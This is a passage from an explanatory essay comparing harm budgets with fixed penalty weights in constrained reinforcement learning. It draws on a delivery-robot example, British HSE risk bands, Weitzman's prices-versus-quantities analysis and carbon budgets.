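The penalty for drifting from the starting model gives some protection, because it discourages strange new ways of answering. Dai and colleagues also retrained their cost model on fresh answers in each round. Han checked the corrected scores against labels throughout one run, and they stayed within 3 percentage points of the labelled rates from the twentieth update onwards. Those labels came from another language model, which caught only 72% of the answers that a human annotator considered harmful. Checks like these have to continue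 throughout training, but Du and colleagues replaced people with a cost model because of the cost of human feedback.

### Use by developers

None of these papers reports that a developer of a leading model uses a harm budget in production. The experiments mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading ones. Girgis and colleagues describe hand-set weights, fixed throughout training, as common practice for large models. According to Chittepu and colleagues, standard RLHF generally trains one reward model for both helpfulness and safety, or combines two separate ones using a rule of thumb.

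A developer could also balance reward against harm without changing the trained model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this while the model is producing its answer.

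## Which number is easier to justify

It would be hard to defend the threshold of 1.495 from the language-model experiments to someone who had received a harmful answer. Supporters of budgets can reply that this was a bad budget, and that a well-chosen one is easier to defend than any weight. They argue that a budget refers only to harm, so people can judge it without knowing how task reward works, and that anyone can compare it with what the agent does. They also argue that existing safety standards can supply the figure, and that extra safety is worth little past some point, so a limit is more suitable than a penalty that applies at every level of harm.

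### A number about harm alone

In the workshop, recording the first agent's rewards in tenths of a step made the multiplier ten times larger and left the budget and the agent's behaviour unchanged. The same happens when somebody multiplies every task reward by any positive number $k$, because the penalised objective becomes

$$k\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda' J_c(\pi) = k\left(J_r(\pi) - \frac{\lambda'}{k}\,J_c(\pi)\right)$$

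so the new multiplier $\lambda'$ has to be $k$ times the old one to have the same effect, and training makes that adjustment. A fixed weight stays where it was, so harm counts for $1/k$ as much as before. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the comparison of different agents' rewards a classic philosophical problem, and a budget avoids the half of it that concerns the agent's own reward.

This is a clear advantage when only the units change, but it's less clear when the task itself becomes more important. Suppose the delivery robot starts carrying defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest, and each step of delay now matters ten times as much. With a weight of 0.5, the robot used to go round the garden but now crosses it, because the four steps it saves are worth 40 and the damage counts for only 10. With a budget of 5, it crosses on one trip in four, as it did with parcels. The multiplier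 has risen from 0.2 to 2, so each unit of damage to the flowers now counts ten times as much, and nobody at the company had to approve the change or even notice it.

Supporters of budgets can answer that the owner's protection shouldn't shrink whenever the company's business becomes more valuable. That seems right if the company has only doubled its prices, but not if the delivery is for someone whose heart has stopped. A single average budget for routine and emergency deliveries would help a little, because the robot would save its crossings for emergencies. But if emergencies made up half of all trips, the robot would still have to go round on half of the emergencies.

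### Comparing the number with what happens

A limit of one collision in 10,000 trips is easy to understand, and a company can check whether it met the limit by counting collisions. Ray and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring training harm by the cost rate, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Counting collisions can't show whether a company used a penalty of \$80.

The count takes longer when the harm is rare. Concluding with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without a collision. The garden's owner cannot conclude from a single crossing that the robot has exceeded a budget of 5, because that budget allows a crossing on one trip in four.

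A published weight is easier to check than a budget in a single case. At $w = 0.1$, the robot should cross only if the shortcut saves more than two steps, so an owner who films it crossing to save one step has evidence of a fault. The owner needs to know how long the other route is, but doesn't need statistics. A regulator with a year of records can check a budget more easily, but a weight may be easier for a resident who has only a video of one trip.

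### Borrowing a limit from safety standards

OpenAI suggested that a self-driving car's constraints should match traffic safety standards. In the same announcement, it hoped that measures like those in Safety Gym would one day help governments write such standards, which suggests that many kinds of AI did not yet have standards on which to base their constraints.

Where standards do exist, they are often more than a cap. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its approach in a 2001 document, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. For the risk of death that an activity imposes on a member of the public, it uses three bands:

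| Annual risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|
| above 1 in 10,000 | stop or change the activity, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| below 1 in a million | usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE calls all these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense.

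In the middle band, HSE compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit, and may require the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2001 it valued preventing a death at about £1 million. Suppose a measure costs £30,000 a year and cuts the annual risk of death for 1,000 people by 1 in 100,000 each. It prevents 0.01 deaths a year, worth £10,000, so someone has to decide whether a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

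The framework therefore combines a budget with a weight. According to HSE, a limit alone can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases and to costs out of proportion to the benefits, while weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person.

The weight also determines the outcome in most cases, since HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, against a limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. If an agent trained under these rules matched that rate, the multiplier on its hard limit would be zero.

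Weights can come from existing standards too. HSE took its £1 million from the figure that the government's transport department used to assess new roads.

Much of a limit's authority comes from how people chose it. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a given site. That figure goes back to the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the plants' risks, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. No parliament has debated how often a robot may cross a garden or a chatbot may insult someone, so HSE's number doesn't have the same legitimacy when a company uses it for such a purpose.

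HSE said in 2025 that it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on what counts as reasonably practicable, but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### When more safety is worth little

Ray and colleagues' claim that safety requirements have a saturation point is true of only some harms. British rules on workplace chemicals used to treat those harms differently from the rest. As HSE described the rules in 2001, one type of exposure limit applied where scientists could find a level that posed minimal risk to workers who breathed the substance every day. For substances that cause cancer or asthma, it was often impossible to find such a level. Regulators then set a different type of limit, based on what good practice could achieve and on social and economic factors, and published a cost-benefit assessment with it.

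Only a limit of the first type marks a saturation point. The second type is a negotiated compromise, and exposure just below it still makes people ill. A harm budget for trampled flowers or lost working time looks much more like the second type, because every unit of harm avoided helps somebody.

Ray and colleagues' own evaluation rules are hard to reconcile with saturation. When two agents both meet the limit and earn the same return, Ray and colleagues give the higher rank to the one that did less harm during training, which makes sense only if harm within the budget still matters.

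### How many trips, copies and people

The people affected by a budget per episode can't judge it until they know how many episodes there will be. Suppose the garden's owner would accept 10 units of damage a week, or one crossing a fortnight. The company starts with one robot that passes the garden ten times a week, so it sets a budget of 1 unit per trip. If it then buys more robots and runs them on the same route with the same budget per trip, the total damage allowed will exceed what the owner would accept.

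| Robots | Trips past the garden each week | Weekly damage at a budget of 1 per trip | Budget per trip that keeps damage at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 0.05 |

If 20 robots each have the original budget, together they cross ten times a week. Each robot is as careful as the first, and each would pass a test of its own expected harm. Likewise, if a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, a budget of 1% allows 100,000 harmful ones.

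The number of people affected also matters. If each trip passes 30 gardens and the budget of 1 covers all of them, the 200 units average fewer than 7 per owner, which each would accept. But all 200 could fall on one owner. If the company gives every owner a separate limit of 10 a week, no owner suffers more than that, but total damage may reach 300.

HSE also separates the risk to an individual from the total across a population. An annual risk of death that seems negligible for one person, such as one in a million, means five deaths a year in a city of 5 million. To turn the individual risk into a training budget, a designer needs to know how often people meet the robots. For someone who passes a robot 500 times a year, the budget is two deaths per billion encounters. Confirming that by observation would take about 1.5 billion encounters without a death, so the company would have to train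 and test on something more common, such as near misses, and guess how many of those lead to a death.

A fixed weight doesn't need to change with the size of the fleet, as long as each unit of damage is as bad as the last. But it doesn't limit the total damage. At a weight of 0.1, 20 robots that save four steps per crossing would do 4,000 units of damage a week to the same garden. If the lawn recovers from one crossing but not from ten, the right weight depends on the size of the fleet too.

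### Mistakes in the harm score

The weight multiplies the harm score and the budget limits it, so an error in the score affects both. If the workshop's designers had set the penalty for failing to make a box at 10 instead of 100, keeping the key and returning it would each count as 8 units of harm. Under a budget of 8, the first agent would then keep the key every time, and the company could truthfully report that it had met its budget.

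Cases like this support the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn harm scores from human data, but this gives no reason to prefer a budget, because a designer could also multiply a learned score by a fixed weight. They also conjecture that splitting an agent's instructions into things to do and things to avoid helps the learner by narrowing the set of possibilities it searches. Their experiments don't test this idea, because the harm scores are hand-written. Turner (2022) is less hopeful, arguing in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that listing every constraint is difficult in the same way as writing a complete reward.

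### Prices against quantities

A budget of 17 in the workshop implies that 90 units of harm are worth one step. Economists have long argued over whether to state the price or the quantity. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) considers a planner who can either set a price or order a quantity. To limit pollution, for example, the planner can charge a tax or set an emission standard.

Weitzman starts by noting that choosing the right price takes exactly the same information as choosing the right quantity, so neither camp can claim that its number is easier to get right. With full knowledge of costs and benefits, prices and quantities lead to the same result. They differ only when the planner is mistaken about the costs.

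For an agent, let $q$ be the amount of harm it prevents, $C(q)$ the return it gives up to do so, and $B(q)$ the benefit to bystanders, with both measured in steps. A fixed weight works as a price, since the agent prevents harm until one more unit would cost it more than the weight. A budget fixes $q$. The designers have to choose before they know exactly what prevention will cost. For small errors, the expected advantage of the weight over the budget is

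$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the designers' error about the cost of preventing one more unit of harm. $C''$ is positive and measures how fast that cost rises as the agent prevents more. $B''$ is negative and measures how fast the benefit of preventing one more unit falls. The formula favours a weight when the cost rises faster than the benefit falls, and a budget when the benefit falls faster.

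Take a robot for which each extra unit of prevention costs 0.02 steps more than the one before, and whose costs turn out 0.2 steps per unit higher or lower than its designers expected. With a weight, it prevents 10 units less than planned when prevention is expensive and 10 units more when it is cheap. Compared with a budget, this flexibility saves the robot 1 step on average. What it costs the bystanders depends on how sharply their benefit falls:

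| Fall in benefit per unit prevented | Saving to the robot | Average loss to bystanders | Advantage of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The case for a budget is clearest when harm has a threshold, as in Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A threshold gives the saturation argument a firmer basis if designers know where it is. If they don't, the expected benefit falls gradually across the range where the threshold might be, and the case for a budget weakens.

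Budgets also do well when each further unit of harm is about as hard to prevent as the last. If a robot passes a thousand identical gardens, and crossing each one saves 4 steps but does 20 units of damage, a weight of 0.19 leads it to cross them all and a weight of 0.21 leads it to cross none. Weitzman points out that when the cost curve is piecewise linear, a price does terribly on the linear segments and as well as a quantity at the kinks. The workshop's frontier has this shape, so a designer who aims for 17 units of harm there and gets the weight slightly wrong ends up with 8 or 98. The slope of the frontier varies so much between tasks that no general answer is likely to hold for every agent.

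The formula leaves out errors about the benefit to bystanders, because they do equal damage under both methods. This matters because designers are often less sure about harm than about task reward. The exception is when avoiding harm gives up the most task reward at the same times that it benefits bystanders most, which favours a budget. Suppose the harm score counts crossings, and on wet days the robot gains most from crossing but each crossing also does the most damage. A robot with a fixed weight then crosses on the days when crossing is most harmful.

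Having many agents helps the case for a weight, because the agents that give up least to prevent harm prevent more of it. If three robots share the same work and what each gives up varies independently, their swings partly cancel, the loss of 2.5 falls to about 0.8, and the weight does slightly better. This advantage mostly disappears if the robots run copies of one policy on similar streets, because they will give up similar amounts. It also disappears if the robots pass different people, since sparing Ana's garden does nothing for Ben's. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that when benefits are independent in this way, quotas that producers can trade are never the most efficient choice, which counts against pooling one budget across a fleet.

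Several companies may share a pavement and choose their numbers separately. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, shows that the original rule still gives each regulator's best choice when pollution crosses borders, if the regulators' uncertainties are independent.

Two things limit how far the result applies. First, to compare the curves, designers must measure harm and return in the same unit, which requires the exchange rate that a budget was supposed to make unnecessary. Second, a learned multiplier controls the amount of harm only during training. An agent trained under an average budget gives harm the same weight, $\lambda^*$, in every state. If roadworks make the pavement slower after release, the frozen policy will cross more gardens, as it would with a fixed weight of $\lambda^*$. To hold the amount of harm steady, the company would have to keep measuring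 it and adjusting the multiplier.

### Carbon budgets and the cost of carbon

Climate policy has a similar dispute. A carbon budget caps total emissions at an amount that should keep warming below a chosen temperature. The social cost of carbon is the estimated monetary damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments can use it as a weight when deciding which emissions cuts are worth making.

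Critics of the fixed weight argue that it depends heavily on how much future harm counts today. Damage of \$1,000 that occurs in 100 years counts as about \$370 today at a discount rate of 1% a year and about \$52 at 3%. A designer makes the same kind of choice when setting the discount factor $\gamma$ for an agent's harm cost. A carbon budget sets no explicit price on the damage, and anyone can compare it with measured emissions. But somebody still had to choose the temperature limit it is based on, and that choice implies a price for the last tonne of carbon the budget allows.

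Weitzman's rule suggests that both sides are partly right. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so one year's emissions barely change how harmful the next tonne is, which favours a price over short periods. But if an ice sheet would collapse once total emissions passed some level, that favours a cap on the total. Similarly, a delivery company might put a weight on small amounts of lawn wear from week to week, and set a cap for the season at the point where the grass stops growing back.

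### Arguments for a particular weight

Turner's thesis offers several ways to justify a weight. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, through a method called attainable utility preservation:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The penalty measures how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals changes compared with doing nothing, and the scale measures that ability if the agent does nothing. Dividing the penalty by the scale makes $\lambda$ independent of the units of those goals. In small gridworlds with a reward of 1 for reaching a square that ended the episode, agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never went there, because the penalty for finishing was $\lambda$. A designer could therefore know before training that useful values lay below 1. The units of the task reward still matter, since with a reward of 10 the cut-off would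 be 10.

Turner loosely interprets $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how badly the stated objective may be wrong. A designer can start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, so that a mistake is likely to leave the agent too timid instead of too destructive. In the workshop, an agent with a weight of 2 waits its turn and earns −33. A designer who finds that return acceptable stops there, while one who wants −25 lowers the weight to just below 1. Either way, the designer is really choosing the lowest acceptable return, and has to justify that number too.

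A later chapter derives the weight from a model in which the agent has a probability $p$ of learning its true objective at each step. The correct weight is then the odds, $p/(1-p)$, so a 10% chance per step gives a weight of 1/9. (The thesis says the weight becomes infinite as $p$ approaches zero, but the formula gives zero.) This justifies a specific weight on the loss of the agent's own ability to pursue the right goal later, which is different from harm to a bystander.

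### Compromises

The easiest compromise is to publish the implied weight on harm beside the budget. HSE similarly keeps two figures, the £1 million benchmark and the actual cost per death prevented by each measure, and accepts that they may reasonably differ. In the workshop, a company that published a budget of 17 would also have to publish that it accepts 90 units of harm to save one step, which few people would tolerate. The weight should be stated in minutes or money, because outsiders can't interpret a multiplier in units of reward. At a corner of the frontier, the budget implies a range of weights, so only a range can be published. The last value of an oscillating multiplier may also be misleading, so it's safer to estimate the weight by training at two nearby budgets and comparing the returns.

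Another option is to charge a minimum weight $w_0$ for all harm and keep the cap on top:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - w_0\,J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The total weight on harm is then $w_0 + \lambda$, which never falls below $w_0$. With a budget of 50 and no minimum, the first agent in the workshop keeps the key in 47% of episodes. With a minimum of 0.05 it always returns the key, which prevents 42 units of harm and adds about half a step. Any minimum between 1/90 and 1 would do the same, so a rough figure is enough. Combining a minimum with a budget is close to how HSE's framework operates. Weitzman also mentions a two-tier price as an alternative that economists had no good theoretical reason to ignore. The drawback of a minimum is that $w_0$ has to change whenever the reward scale does, so the designers lose the protection that a budget alone gave them. Even so,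 it deals with unpenalized harm below the budget better than the other compromises do.

Designers can also draw the frontier first and choose a point on it. The three behaviours that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report are a small example. Giving up one step spares the other agent 90 units of harm, and giving up another eight steps spares it 8 more. Most people would choose the middle behaviour without discussing a weight or a budget. Seeing the frontier also removes much of the uncertainty about costs that makes Weitzman's two methods differ. However, drawing the frontier takes many training runs, and the result depends on who chooses the point. A company that looks at the returns first may pick the most profitable point it thinks it can defend and call the harm at that point its budget.

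Inferring the limit from human behaviour would avoid asking anyone for a number. Turner notes that one such method learns constraints from an expert's demonstrations and assumes that the expert chooses better options more often, in a particular mathematical pattern. Even perfect demonstrations may not determine the number, because someone who always returns the key could have a budget of 8 or any weight between 1/90 and 1. The method also copies whatever people already do. If the human courier always cut through the garden, the inferred budget would be 20.

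Finally, designers can train one policy that accepts any budget, as Sootla and colleagues did by including the remaining budget in the state. The company could then set a low limit near a school, or let each neighbourhood choose its own. People can choose the budget after seeing the agent at work, when they are better able to judge what it should be. But the budget also becomes much easier to change. Weitzman warned that flexible controls are more vulnerable to special interests, and a company under pressure to deliver faster could raise the budget overnight without retraining the agent.
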